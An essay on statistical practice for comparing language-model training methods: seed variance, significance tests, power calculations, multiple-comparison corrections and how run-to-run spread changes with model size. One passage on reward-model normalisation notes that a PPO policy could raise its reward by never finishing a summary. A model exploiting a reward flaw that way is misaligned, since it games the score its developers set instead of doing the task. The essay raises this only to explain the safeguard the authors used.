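A matched permutation test can't reach the 5% level with five seeds, even if one method wins on all of them. For PolicyLong, the smallest possible p-value from this test is 0.25, while the t-test gave 0.004. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of training a 0.5B model that generates text by filling in masked words. With three seeds per method, the worst run of one beat the best run of the other on all four measures. Welch's test gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008, while a permutation test would have given 0.10.

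The t-test is more sensitive because it uses the distance between the groups as well as the order of the scores. But to get a small p-value from that distance, it has to assume that the scores are normally distributed, which three runs can't confirm. This assumption matters much more when the groups barely separate than when they are many SDs apart, as in both of these studies, where only a very odd distribution would overturn the conclusion.

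The two tests often agree when there is little difference between the methods. *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026) compared two ways of approximating a model's internal state on the same five language models. One had the lower error on three models and the other on two. The difference was not significant under either the matched t-test (p = 0.475) or the sign-flip test (p = 0.75).

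Colas and colleagues warn against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs because their simulations produced too many false positives. These must come from their code. In their tables, the test detects a difference of half a standard deviation 12% of the time with three runs per method, but a test that considers every way to divide the six runs between the methods, including the actual one, could never reach the 5% level.

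### Why pooled answers give false precision

Researchers sometimes pool the answers from all runs and test them as one large sample. Li's five runs per variant on 1,319 questions give 6,595 answers for each variant. If those answers were independent, the standard error of the gap between ORPO and DPO would be 0.87 points instead of 1.05, and the p-value would be about 0.000002 instead of 0.013. Across all 19 comparisons with DPO, pooling would give eight significant differences at Li's strict threshold, while Welch's test gives one.

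Answers from the same run come from the same trained model, so they aren't independent. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that its 200 test questions don't count as 200 training seeds.

*Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models trained on their own answers, has a case where pooling results across seeds would have hidden the main result. With one method, which keeps the answers that most samples agree on, accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points on three seeds. The paper reports these results separately on the grounds that three seeds are too few to justify one pooled p-value.

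Two approaches use individual answers and still respect the runs. The first is the Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues developed for their BERT models. It takes these steps:

1. Draw a new set of runs for each method at random from the existing ones, with replacement. For matched runs, draw the same seeds for both methods.
2. Draw a new set of test items in the same way and use it for both methods.
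3. Compute the gap between the methods on these runs and items.
4. Repeat many times. The share of repeats in which the gap has the wrong sign is a one-sided p-value.

Sellam and colleagues used the multi-bootstrap to compare continued training on text with swapped pronouns against training on such text from the start, which they did for 25 models. Training from the start seemed to reduce bias by a further 0.064. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the test items (60 occupations) and 0.132 when they resampled both, so ignoring either source of uncertainty would have made the result look more certain than it was.

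The Multi-Bootstrap is designed for many runs. Colas and colleagues found that an ordinary bootstrap over runs gave far too many false positives unless each method had more than 40 runs, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) sets the minimum at 20. RLHF comparisons rarely have that many runs.

The second approach is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the gap and the sources of variation together. For a method comparison, it could take this form:

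score = baseline mean + β · (1 for the new method, 0 for the old) + item effect + run effect + residual

The model treats the item and run effects as random and estimates their variances from the data. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, fit such models with and without β and compare how well they explain the scores. If L₀ is the likelihood without β and L₁ the likelihood with it, −2 · log(L₀/L₁) follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom when β is zero and the sample is large. Researchers can also add terms to test whether a method helps more on certain kinds of input.

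Hagmann and colleagues' equations for this test include an item effect but no run effect. To support a claim about training methods, the statistical model needs both. Without a run effect, it treats answers from the same run as independent after adjusting for item difficulty, which brings back the pooling problem. The chi-squared approximation is also unreliable with only a few runs. In that case, it is simpler to average each run's answers into one score and compare the methods with Welch's test, which supports a claim about the specific questions used.

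### Nineteen comparisons at once

A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 19 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The 19 variants that Li compared with DPO share the same DPO runs, so the tests aren't independent and the exact figure differs, but it is still above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/19, or 0.0026. It keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, no matter how the tests are related. Only SimPO met this threshold, and it was 11.5 points worse than DPO. ORPO missed it with a p-value of 0.013. DPOP led DPO by 3.85 points but also missed it, with a p-value of 0.019. A permutation test with five runs per method could not have met the threshold, since its smallest possible p-value is 0.008.

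Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18 and so on, and stops at the first failure. It makes no difference for Li's table, because ORPO's p-value is also above 0.0028. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses Holm's method within seven groups of related tests, ranging from 10 to 150 tests each. Researchers should base such groups on the study's questions, because choosing them after seeing the results can make almost any result pass.

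The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of q · k/19, where q is the acceptable share. Every result up to the last one at or below its limit is declared significant. With q at 5%, again only SimPO is significant. With q at 10%, the fourth p-value, AlphaPO's 0.0204, is just below its limit of 0.0211, so the first four results are significant. SimPO and AlphaPO are worse than DPO, and ORPO and DPOP are better.

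A claim that ORPO beats DPO should meet the strict threshold. A 10% false discovery rate is reasonable for choosing which variants to test with more runs, and it would identify two promising ones.

### Do loss functions hardly matter?

Li concludes from this table that changes to the loss function yield negligible gains, of about one point, and advises practitioners to use ordinary DPO. The test results don't support that conclusion. Failing to reject equality means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may also be compatible with a large one. ORPO's 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points, DPOP's from 0.8 to 6.9 and IPO's from −0.2 to 5.4. These intervals are unadjusted, and the true gains of the top variants are probably smaller than observed because they were the best of 19. Even so, the intervals include a wide range of gains that most developers would want.

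Li defends the conclusion with a calculation that overstates the test's power, the probability that it detects a true gap of a given size. Li states that five runs per variant give 80% power for gaps of one point or 0.8 SDs, but for a gap of 0.8 SDs they give about 20% power at the 5% level and only about 2% at the Bonferroni threshold. With DPO's SD of 2.27, one point is only 0.44 SDs, for which the power is about 10% at the 5% level. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, Welch's test with five runs reached nearly 80% power only when the gap was two SDs, which would be about 4.5 points for DPO.

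Taken at face value, the table as a whole is still evidence that the variants differ, though with five runs each it is hard to establish which ones beat DPO. Excluding AlphaPO and SimPO, which scored far below the rest, leaves 18 methods. If these all had the same true mean, their sample means would differ only through run-to-run variation. The average variance within methods is 5.7, so means of five runs would have a variance of about 5.7/5 = 1.1. The actual variance of the 18 means is 5.8, five times as large. An F-test of this ratio gives a p-value far below 0.001.

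The table may be unreliable, though, because the matching final losses of 12 variants suggest that their five runs were copies. If so, the results of Welch's test and the F-test can't be interpreted in the usual way. Li's data don't establish how much the choice of loss function matters.

### How to show that two methods are equivalent

To support a claim of no important difference, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest gap they would consider unimportant, and then test two hypotheses: that A's true mean is below B's by at least the margin, and that it is above B's by at least the margin. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the gap lies within the margin. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap fits entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each of the two tests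 leaves 5% on one side.)

The Hinge variant came closest to DPO in Li's table, with a mean of 49.87 (SD 2.43), a gap of 0.11 points and a p-value of 0.94. This high p-value is not strong evidence that the methods are equal, because the standard error of the gap is 1.49 points and the 90% interval runs from −2.7 to 2.9. With a margin of one point, the equivalence test fails clearly, with a p-value of 0.28. These runs support equivalence only if a gap of almost three points is considered unimportant.

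With five runs per method and equal SDs, the 90% interval extends about 1.2 SDs on either side of the observed difference. Even if the two means were identical, the SD would have to be below about 0.85 points to establish equivalence within one point. In Li's table, only ORPO and IPO had SDs that low. Showing that two methods are nearly equal therefore tends to take more runs than showing that one is much better.

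Researchers must choose the margin before seeing the results, since anyone can pick a wide enough margin afterward. The margin should reflect the decision being made. A developer choosing between two methods of equal cost might care about a half-point difference, but might ignore a two-point difference if the alternative cost six times as much.

### Unequal tuning and picking the best run

Every test described above assumes that the scores fairly represent the methods. If one method had better settings, or if researchers reported only its luckiest run, the comparison is biased, and more runs will only make the biased gap look more certain.

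Hagmann and colleagues reran a published comparison between BART, a language model that they fine-tuned to summarise news articles, and a version with an added training technique called R3F. When they compared the best run of each, R3F won by 44.72 to 44.15 on a measure of word overlap with reference summaries. When they averaged R3F over 30 runs covering all the settings its developers had listed, BART won by 44.15 to 41.06. Both differences had p-values below 0.0001. The strength of R3F's penalty, one of those settings, accounted for 15% of the variance in scores, and the random seed for 0.7%. The first test compared BART with R3F's best run and the second with R3F's average, so a reader could not have predicted either result from the other's p-value.

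Li used default settings for all 20 variants and argues that tuning is unlikely to change the conclusion because even the top variant failed to win significantly. But that variant's observed lead was about 2.5 SDs, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that no real difference exists. The settings may also explain the one significant result. SimPO and DPO both used β = 0.1, but DPO multiplies β by log-probabilities summed over a whole answer, while SimPO multiplies it by the average per token. SimPO's target margin was 0.5, so a pair reaches the margin only when the preferred answer's average log-probability per token is 5 higher, which typically makes its tokens about 150 times as probable. SimPO might do much better with another β.

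Comparisons are fairer when every method gets the same tuning budget. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 methods on a 2B Gemma model. For each method, they tried three values of each of three settings, after consulting the methods' developers. The whole project took more than 3,500 training runs. Equal budgets don't guarantee equally good tuning, though. The best learning rate was often the lowest they tried, so some methods might have improved with a lower one.

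Spangher and colleagues then picked the best runs from each search and measured their win rates against the SFT model on 200 prompts. They chose 200 to have 80% power, which is enough to distinguish a true win rate of about 60% from 50%. Comparing two trained methods with each other is harder. On Reddit summaries, GRPO had a win rate of 75% and DPO 69%, according to the larger judge. If the two samples were independent, the standard error of that 6-point gap would be about 4.5 points, not counting seed variance.

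Picking the best run also inflates scores by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 SDs above the method's mean, the best of five 1.2 SDs and the best of 27 about 2 SDs. A search over three values for each of three settings has 27 combinations, so even if the settings made no difference, the best run would still average about 2 SDs above the mean. For a method with DPO's spread, that is about 4.5 points, which is more than ORPO's lead.

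Comparing the best run of each method favors the less stable one. With the means and SDs in Li's table, the best of five runs would average 54.6 for ORPO and 52.4 for DPO, which cuts ORPO's lead from 4.1 points to 2.2.

The same applies to checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Reporting the highest of ten noisy checkpoint scores inflates the result, though usually by less than reporting the best of ten separate runs, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* avoids this by using the checkpoint at step 2,000 for every run. In Li's core comparison at 1.5B, the score for GSPO, another online method, comes from a checkpoint after one of the three planned passes through the data, so its 18-point deficit against SGRPO may partly reflect shorter training.

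It helps to report how the result changes with the chosen setting. Jia and colleagues refreshed PolicyLong's training data in four stages, the highest-scoring of the five options they tried on the same benchmark. But versions with two, three and five stages also beat EntropyLong, by 1.2 to 1.6 points, so picking the best number of stages can explain only a small part of the lead.

A more general remedy is to use separate runs and questions for tuning and testing. Researchers can tune both methods with equal effort on development questions, fix the settings and the rule for picking a checkpoint, and then train each method again with new seeds. If they report every new run's score on questions they haven't used before, luck during tuning can't inflate the scores, and Welch's t-test on the new runs compares the two methods as tuned.

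## How many training runs a comparison needs

When researchers retrain two methods with new seeds, the number of runs they need depends mainly on how large the spread between runs is compared with the smallest difference worth detecting between the methods.

### The power formula

Suppose both methods have the same SD and each gets n runs. Each mean has a standard error of SD/√n, so the standard error of the gap is:

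SE(gap) = SD · √(2/n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a gap significant if it is larger than about 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is exactly that large, the observed gap will exceed the threshold only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, since a normally distributed value has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 SDs below its mean. The true gap must therefore equal (1.96 + 0.84) · SD · √(2/n), and solving for n gives:

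n = 2 · (z_α + z_β)² · SD² / gap²

Here z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. The factor of 2 is there because both means are uncertain. With 80% power, n is about 16 · (SD/gap)², so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs.

If the methods have different SDs, the sum of their variances replaces 2 · SD². With Li's SDs for ORPO (0.60) and DPO (2.27), detecting a 2-point gap takes 11 runs of each method, or 22 in total. Giving more runs to the less stable method reduces the total. Four runs of ORPO and 13 of DPO, or 17 in total, estimate the gap slightly more precisely than 11 of each.

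The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when n is small because it treats the SD as known. A t-test accounts for the uncertainty in estimating it. The table gives the number of runs per method needed for 80% power.

| True gap, in SDs | Formula | t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 64 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |

The correction adds only one or two runs per method, but that matters when there are few runs. For a gap of three SDs, the uncorrected formula gives two runs per method, and a t-test with that many would have only about 39% power.

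### Verma's variance budget

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) applies the formula to RLVR experiments on one or a few GPUs, where the SD between seeds was about 5 percentage points. At that SD, detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gap takes 44, and a 2-point gap takes 99. Verma notes that many published gains are about 2 points and that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

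The SD in the formula has to come from independent runs of the same configuration. Verma rules out three other measures: variation between checkpoints of one run, sampling error from a limited test set, and variation between prompts. Researchers can calculate all three from a single run, so none of them measures how much the results would change if they trained again. For example, a model with 50% accuracy on 500 questions has an item sampling error of 2.2 points. Using that as the SD would give four runs per method for a 5-point gap, while Verma's SD between seeds gives 16.

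Verma also grades observed gains by the number of runs. In the table, a 5-point gain is "suggestive" with three runs and "defensible" with 16, but the caption has it as defensible with three. The caption is wrong, because with an SD of 5 points and three runs per method, a t-test would detect a true 5-point gap only about 16% of the time. The true gap would have to be about 15 points for 80% power.

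Low power also exaggerates the gaps that reach significance. Even if researchers knew that the SD was 5 points, the averages of two sets of three runs would have to differ by 8 points to be significant. If the true gap were 5 points, any significant result in the right direction would overstate it by at least 60%.

The formula is meant for planning experiments and is less suited to grading finished ones, the purpose it serves in Verma's table. With 16 runs per method and an SD of 5 points, an observed gap of only 3.6 points would be significant. Once the results are in, a significance test or a confidence interval is more informative than the planned number of runs.

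### Why borrowing an SD is risky

Researchers who take an SD from another study instead of repeating their own runs can be badly misled, as Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) show in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds, using supervised training rather than RLHF, and measured how unequally it served different groups of speakers. One measure divides the word error rate of the worst-served group by that of the best-served group.

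For models trained on 460 hours of speech, this ratio for ethnic groups had an SD of 0.278 between seeds. Detecting a difference of 0.5 between two systems would take five runs of each. With 960 hours, one run of each would be enough by the same formula, although a single run can't provide an estimate of the SD. The larger dataset was also more varied, so its size may not explain the whole change. The spread between seeds didn't fall steadily with more data, since it grew by a factor of 1.37 between 100 and 460 hours, which nearly doubles the number of runs needed. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that researchers must estimate the requirement for each training regime rather than reuse one from another regime. They also warn that their figures, based on six runs, are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

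The number of runs needed also depends on the test data. For accents in a different dataset, the ratio had an SD of 1.219, so detecting the same difference of 0.5 would take 94 runs per system. The six models' overall error rates differed by 0.04 points on speech similar to the training data and by 8.57 points on that other dataset.

Reveron-Fonseca found that the number of runs needed also depends on the measure for small agents that navigate grid worlds. Detecting a 10-point gap in final success took 11 matched pairs of runs. The area under the learning curve needed only three pairs, while a yes-or-no measure of whether the agent had learned the task needed 93. A fixed rule such as "use ten seeds" therefore can't suit every measure.

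Estimating the SD from a pilot experiment is safer than borrowing one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends about ten seeds for a matched comparison. Researchers use them to estimate the SD of the differences, then calculate how many runs they need to detect the smallest improvement they care about. That improvement shouldn't simply be the gap in the pilot, which may be largely luck. Ten seeds is more than most RLHF studies can run, and smaller pilots give very rough estimates of the number of runs needed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimated an SD of 4.4 points from three runs and calculated that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per configuration. Because an SD based on three runs is so uncertain, the true requirement could be anywhere from 3 to about 400.

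### Getting more from each run

Testing a model more thoroughly usually takes much less compute than training another one, and it reduces the part of the spread between runs that comes from the evaluation. The table gives the approximate number of runs per method needed to detect a 2-point gap on a fixed set of questions. It reuses the invented variances from the discussion of evaluation noise, with a seed SD of 1.5 points, and starts from 500 questions with one answer each.

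| Evaluation | SD between measured scores | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, 1 answer each | 2.2 points | 19 |
| 500 questions, 8 answers each | 1.8 points | 12 |
| 5,000 questions, 1 answer each | 1.6 points | 10 |
| Unlimited questions | 1.5 points | 9 |

A larger test set reduces every part of this spread except the seed variance, so the comparison would still need nine runs even with a perfect evaluation. In the speech study, expanding the accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the interval for evaluation error nine times narrower, but the SD between seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219.

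Sampling several answers per item reduces only the answer noise. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) tested models with 32 answers to each of 30 competition problems, and repeating the test on the same models still gave SDs of 0.7 to 1.2 points. The DeepSeek model that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested would show similar noise, since its SD of 4.8 points with one answer per problem would fall to 0.85 with 32. So answer noise can still be noticeable on a very small test, even with many answers per problem.

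Extra evaluation helps more when the original measure is noisier. In the grid-world study, evaluating every agent three times lowered the number of pairs needed to detect a 5-point gap in final success only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation came from training. For the yes-or-no verdict, whose variation was mostly evaluation noise, the extra evaluations halved the number of pairs needed to detect a 10-point gap, from 93 to 46.

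Averaging the scores of late checkpoints reduces the variation from one training step to the next. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested this in pretraining by using small models to predict which of two datasets would produce a better 1B model. Averaging the scores of the final checkpoints, for both the small and the large models, raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% on a 30-benchmark average. This does not remove a run's deviation from the method's average, because all checkpoints of the run share it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* therefore averages the checkpoints within each seed first, then treats each seed as one result.

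Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models of 1B parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the late checkpoints of one run also tended to vary more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. A team with only one run can therefore use its late checkpoints to estimate which benchmarks are noisier. But the two SDs can be correlated without being equal, so this result is consistent with Verma's warning against using the checkpoint SD in the power formula.

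Matching runs removes the seed variation that two methods share, which multiplies the required number of runs by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their scores. In Sharma's economic simulator, 22 matched pairs gave a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for the effect of a universal basic income on a measure of wealth inequality. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018. Getting the narrower interval without matching would have taken about 20 times as many runs. An RLHF team can't count on such a reduction until it has measured the correlation, so planning with ρ = 0 is safer.

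Changing the training setup can reduce seed variance. Verma found that the SD was about a third as large when the model's weights were compressed to 4 bits instead of stored in the usual 16. This reduced the number of runs needed for one comparison from 56 to about seven. However, the result then concerns 4-bit training, and the methods may rank differently at 16 bits.

A stopping rule can save runs when the gap turns out to be large, though it doesn't reduce any source of variance. Adding runs until the p-value drops below 0.05 raises the false positive rate, to about 14% with five checks. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) instead fixes the batch size, the maximum number of runs and the overall error rate in advance. Its permutation test then uses stricter thresholds to allow for the repeated checks.

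Mathieu and colleagues tried this on simulated robots, with batches of five runs per algorithm and a maximum of 30. On one task, five runs each were enough to show that an algorithm called SAC beat PPO. On another, it took ten runs to show that SAC beat two other algorithms, and the comparison with PPO reached the maximum without a clear difference. That result doesn't establish that SAC and PPO perform equally on the task, although Mathieu and colleagues describe it that way. They acknowledge that large numbers of runs are impossible when each run takes weeks, as in language model training.

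### When only one recipe can be repeated

If a team can repeat one configuration but not the others, it can use the SD of the repeated runs to judge single runs of other methods. The standard error of a gap between two single runs is √2 · SD, so the gap must exceed 1.96 · √2 · SD, or 2.77 SDs, to be significant at the 5% level. With Verma's SD of 5 points, that is about 14 points.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a similar approach for RLVR on mathematics problems, with an 8B model. They wanted to know which design choices would give the best results after very long training. For each run, they tracked the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers per problem every 100 steps, and fitted this curve:

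R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate at which the curve flattens out, C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. For ScaleRL, the recommended recipe, the fit gave A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542. According to this curve, the model makes 90% of its total gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000. Fitting a curve to many checkpoints smooths out the noise between steps, but if a run scores high by chance throughout training, its fitted curve will still be too high.

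Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL three times to estimate this remaining variation. The fitted values of A varied by at most ±0.015, which they rounded up to an error margin of 0.02. They then undid ScaleRL's design choices one at a time and trained each variant once, for 16,000 GPU-hours. The values of A were all within the margin, so they concluded that the variants reached similar final pass rates and differed mainly in efficiency. Training seven such variants two more times each would have taken 224,000 GPU-hours, over half of the roughly 400,000 that the whole study used.

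The method assumes that other recipes vary as much from run to run as ScaleRL does. This is plausible for a variant with one changed component, but less so for the baseline recipe in the same study, which became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. The same margin may not suit all preference methods either, since Li's estimated SDs differed widely. Khatri and colleagues could have tested the assumption by running the variant most likely to be unstable two more times, which would have taken 32,000 GPU-hours.

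The margin is also too narrow for comparing single runs. If the three fitted values of A spanned the full ±0.015 band, their SD would be at least 0.015. The difference between two single runs would then have to be about 0.04 to be significant, or about 0.09 after allowing for the uncertainty in an SD estimated from only three runs. So values within 0.02 of each other are compatible with a real difference of several percentage points. The margin is more useful for large effects. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, though even this gap only just reaches the stricter threshold.

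The evidence on efficiency is weaker. Khatri and colleagues fixed A at a shared average and compared the values of B, which were 2.01 with ScaleRL's usual loss function and 1.77 with an alternative, DAPO. They write that a margin for B is difficult to estimate because it may differ between algorithms. Without one, a single run of each variant can't show how much of the gap between 2.01 and 1.77 is due to chance.

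An SD borrowed from another study is weaker still, but it gives readers a sense of scale. *SPICE* (2026), a pretraining study, trained each configuration once and cites a related study in which validation loss had an SD of at most 0.011 over four seeds. By the 2.77 rule, two single runs would have to differ by about 0.03. The borrowed SD comes from 134M-parameter models, while *SPICE* also trained 551M-parameter models.

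### The cost to small laboratories

Demanding many runs could exclude researchers who can barely afford one. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) argues that only the best-funded laboratories can pay the growing cost of measuring statistical uncertainty and reproducing earlier work. At $3 per GPU-hour, 16 runs of each of two methods would cost about $1.5 million if each run took 16,000 GPU-hours.

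Li responds that useful comparisons can cost far less. The whole study cost about $705, or roughly $3 per run, so 32 average runs would cost about $100. A small group can therefore afford to study seed variance thoroughly in small models, but this helps a group studying large models only if the results carry over.

*SPICE* defends its single runs differently, by arguing that the money was better spent on tuning. This can be right. In the summarisation experiment by Hagmann and colleagues, one training setting mattered far more than the seed. But a team can't know that the seed matters so little until it has repeated a run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* measured its seed variance only after spending several weeks treating disappointing accuracy as a data problem and building five more datasets. Two additional runs at the start could have saved much of that work.

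Small laboratories can also follow Verma's advice to choose an effect size their budget lets them detect and stop reporting smaller differences. Three runs per method can still establish a gap of more than three SDs, which may be enough to show that a method fails badly or works much better than another.

*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* suggests that reviewers give more weight to rigorous methods than to impressive results, and accept more critiques and reproductions of earlier work. A laboratory that can afford only a few runs could then publish them as a replication, and others could add their own. Sharing trained models, as Sellam and colleagues did, also saves others from having to repeat the training.

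## How run-to-run variation changes with model size

A laboratory that can afford to repeat only small training runs might want to use the SD of those runs to plan or judge comparisons between large models. This works only if the SD stays about the same as models grow, or changes predictably. The SD could change in either direction. A larger pretrained model does better on most tasks from the start, so training may change it less and runs may differ less. But a larger model may also be better at exploiting flaws in a reward, which could make runs differ more. Developers also often train large models with different settings, which could itself change the SD.

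Few studies have repeated their runs at more than one model size, and those that have usually did three or four runs per size, so the evidence doesn't settle how variation changes with size. The results also mix two things that can change separately: how much successful runs differ from one another, and how often runs fail. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) pretrained one small language model eight times, changing only the initial weights and the data order, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Five runs reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. If a larger model failed less often, the standard deviation across all eight runs would fall sharply, even if its successful runs varied just as much.

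### How to compare two spreads

The standard test divides one variance by the other:

F = s₁² / s₂²

If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same true variance, this ratio follows an F-distribution with n₁ − 1 and n₂ − 1 degrees of freedom. The table shows how far apart two SDs must be for the difference to be statistically significant.

| Runs at each size | Ratio of SDs needed for significance at the 5% level |
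|---|---|
| 3 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 1.6 |

If a larger model had half the standard deviation of a smaller one, researchers would need about 18 runs at each size for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an F-test. The F-test also depends much more than a t-test on the results being normally distributed. One failed run can produce a significant variance ratio even if the successful runs vary equally at both sizes.

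### Summarisation models at 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B

Huang and colleagues provide the most closely controlled evidence on RLHF itself. They ran the whole pipeline with four seeds at each of three sizes of Pythia, an open model family. The data, batch sizes, KL penalty and learning rate (3 × 10⁻⁶ at every stage) were the same for all sizes. The table gives results for their reward models, with SDs across seeds.

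| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Reddit summaries (%) | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 66.9 ± 0.3 | 68.9 ± 0.4 |
| Accuracy on news summaries (%) | 62.7 ± 1.3 | 66.5 ± 1.0 | 68.6 ± 0.3 |
| Mean reward | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 0.9 ± 2.4 | 4.8 ± 1.5 |
| SD of rewards across summaries | 1.66 ± 0.09 | 1.36 ± 0.21 | 1.91 ± 0.08 |

Whether the reward models appeared to become more or less consistent with size depended on the test data. On Reddit summaries, the SD of accuracy doubled between 1B and 6.9B, but with four runs at each size, the p-value is about 0.28. On news summaries, which the models never saw in training, the SD fell to about a quarter of its 1B value. The p-value for that change is about 0.04, but the results include 40 accuracy measures, so a few p-values that low would be unsurprising.

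The Reddit comparisons are also split into 16 batches, each with its own accuracy and SD. The typical SD, calculated as the square root of the mean variance across batches, is 1.6 points at 1B, 1.3 at 2.8B and 1.1 at 6.9B. Larger reward models may therefore vary less between runs on any particular kind of comparison, even though their overall accuracy varies no less. However, the same four seeds were used for all 16 batches, so one unusual reward model could affect many of them.

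Mean reward varied by one or two units between seeds, which is mostly harmless because adding a constant to every score doesn't change how a reward model ranks summaries. Before PPO, Huang and colleagues shift the scores so that human-written summaries average zero. This adjustment matters because their PPO program gives any summary without an end marker a fixed score of −1. Without it, if a reward model's typical score were −3, the policy could raise its reward by never finishing a summary.

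Differences in reward scale are harder to dismiss because, under the same KL penalty, a reward model that spreads its scores more widely makes the policy drift further. The scale varied between seeds by about 5% of its average at 1B, 15% at 2.8B and 4% at 6.9B, with no clear trend.

Huang and colleagues' best 6.9B policy beat the human-written summaries on nearly 80% of prompts. The team charts the win rates of individual PPO runs but doesn't list them, so readers can't apply the F-test to the finished policies. It did release the models from every seed and stage, so other researchers could score them again and calculate the missing SDs.

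### Code models at 7B and 32B

The strongest quantitative evidence that larger models vary less from run to run comes from RLVR. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve competitive programming problems using three versions of the reward. These required a program to pass only tests with short inputs, tests with short and medium inputs, or every test. They ran each version with three seeds at both 7B and 32B, for 18 runs in all.

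After 6,000 steps, the share of attempts that solved a problem had an SD of about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7B and no more than 0.5 at 32B. At 32B, for example, the models averaged 61.7 ± 0.5% with the easiest reward and 61.6 ± 0.2% with the strictest. (A caption attributes these scores to the hard problems alone, but the models failed 55% to 58% of those, so the figures must cover the whole benchmark.)

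The three versions of the reward provide six degrees of freedom at each size. With SDs of 0.85 and 0.4, in the middle of the reported ranges, the F-test gives a p-value of about 0.09. This is suggestive but not conclusive, though it is better evidence than a single group of three runs could offer.

Zheng and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with smaller models being more sensitive to initialisation. But all runs at one size start from the same fine-tuned weights, so the seed presumably affects the results through the order of the problems and the programs the model samples.

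The 7B and 32B models differ in more than size. The 7B model is a Qwen model that the team fine-tuned on public reasoning data, while the 32B model is CWM, a code model from Meta. Both used the same learning rate, but the 32B runs took four times as many steps to reach it. Any of these differences could affect how much runs vary.

Even at 32B, some measures varied a lot between runs. The three models trained with the strictest reward had overall scores with an SD of 0.2, but the share of their attempts on hard problems that gave wrong answers or crashed was 49.0 ± 3.3%. Randomness in the sampled answers can explain only part of this variation, because each model gave ten answers to each of 123 hard problems, so sampling alone would produce an SD of at most 1.4 points. Models with similar overall scores can therefore have real differences in how they fail.

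*The Illusion of Diversity*, another RLVR study, shows no such decline with size. Its leads, each from the same three seeds, had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points at 1.5B and 0.3 at 7B.

### Evidence from pretraining

Larger models may vary less between runs because differences between seeds shrink late in their pretraining. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds. At first the models agreed because they all gave nearly uniform predictions. Their predictions then converged sharply and diverged sharply. Late in training they slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones.

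This result concerns variation between pretraining runs, which most RLHF comparisons leave out because all their runs start from one pretrained model. It also measures agreement in predictions, and two models can predict different words yet score the same on a test. Still, if larger models generally learn language in more similar ways, the reward models and policies trained from them might also be more alike.

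Pretraining researchers now have much better data for studying such questions. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family that Huang and colleagues used, giving it ten seeds at each of five sizes. An RLHF study of the same design would need 50 runs of the full pipeline.

### Evidence that larger models can vary as much or more

Li suggests that training becomes less stable as models grow, because DPO's scores on school arithmetic varied more at 3B than at 1.5B. The variance was 0.56 across the three repaired runs at 1.5B and 8.08 across the two at 3B. The test gives:

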